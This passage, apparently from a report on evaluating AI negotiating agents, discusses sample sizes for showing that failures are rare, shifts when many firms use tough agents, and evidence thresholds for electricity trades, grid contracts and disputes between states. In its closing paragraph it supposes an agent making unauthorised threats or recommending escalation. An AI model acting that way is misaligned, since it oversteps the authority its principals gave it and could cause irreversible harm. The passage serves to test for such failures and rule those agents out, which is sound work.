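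Showing that failures are rare takes many test negotiations. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent negotiation, the chance of seeing no failures in n negotiations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in 1,800 negotiations can therefore be fairly confident only that the agent fails less than once in 600. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take about 30,000 negotiations without a failure, and these would have to resemble real ones. Testers can find rare failures faster by searching for the situations that cause them, but they then learn less about how often those situations arise.

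Behaviour can also change once everyone uses similar agents. If A tests the tough agent from the earlier example only against measured ones, it will expect 60 MW. As other firms copy A, its average falls. If one in ten talks between tough agents fails, A averages less than the original 50 MW once more than two-thirds of its opponents are tough. A could anticipate this by repeating its tests with different proportions of tough opponents, much as Concordia's resident and visitor scenarios do, but it still could not predict which new agents its rivals would build in response.

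### How much evidence is enough

No accepted standard exists for testing a negotiating system before release, and the thresholds below are a matter of judgement. They depend mainly on how much harm a mistake could cause and whether anyone could reverse it.

A few thousand simulated talks against at least five other models and some hostile and erratic programs would be enough to start in a low-stakes market, such as one for trades of 2 MW for an evening. If none of 3,000 talks produced a losing deal that got past the software check, the true rate of such deals is probably below 1 in 1,000. If a bad trade can lose A at most $500, the expected loss is then less than 50 cents per trade. A should next begin real trades under a daily loss limit, have a person read a sample of them, and stop if the results are worse than in the tests. The market's operator should check separately that customers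 are not paying more.

A contract for the grid connection itself needs different evidence. At $60,000 per megawatt a year, 50 MW is worth $3 million a year to A. An agent that makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 talks could still complete 300 simulated talks without one. The tests should use the real terms, several models that B might choose, and experienced negotiators in B's role. People who did not build the system should run them and estimate the harm to households. If the agent does at least as well as A's own negotiators on the same cases, A could let it prepare the talks and propose terms, while a person makes the binding offers. A should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model.

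Today's simulations, however many are run, cannot justify letting an agent make binding offers or threats in a dispute between states. There are too few real cases to compare the simulations with, and a single failure could be irreversible. Tests can still rule agents out. If an agent makes an unauthorised threat, or recommends escalation when an acceptable settlement is available, a government should not use it even as an adviser. An agent that passes could help diplomats prepare, provided they have first worked with it in exercises and checked its advice against their own judgment.
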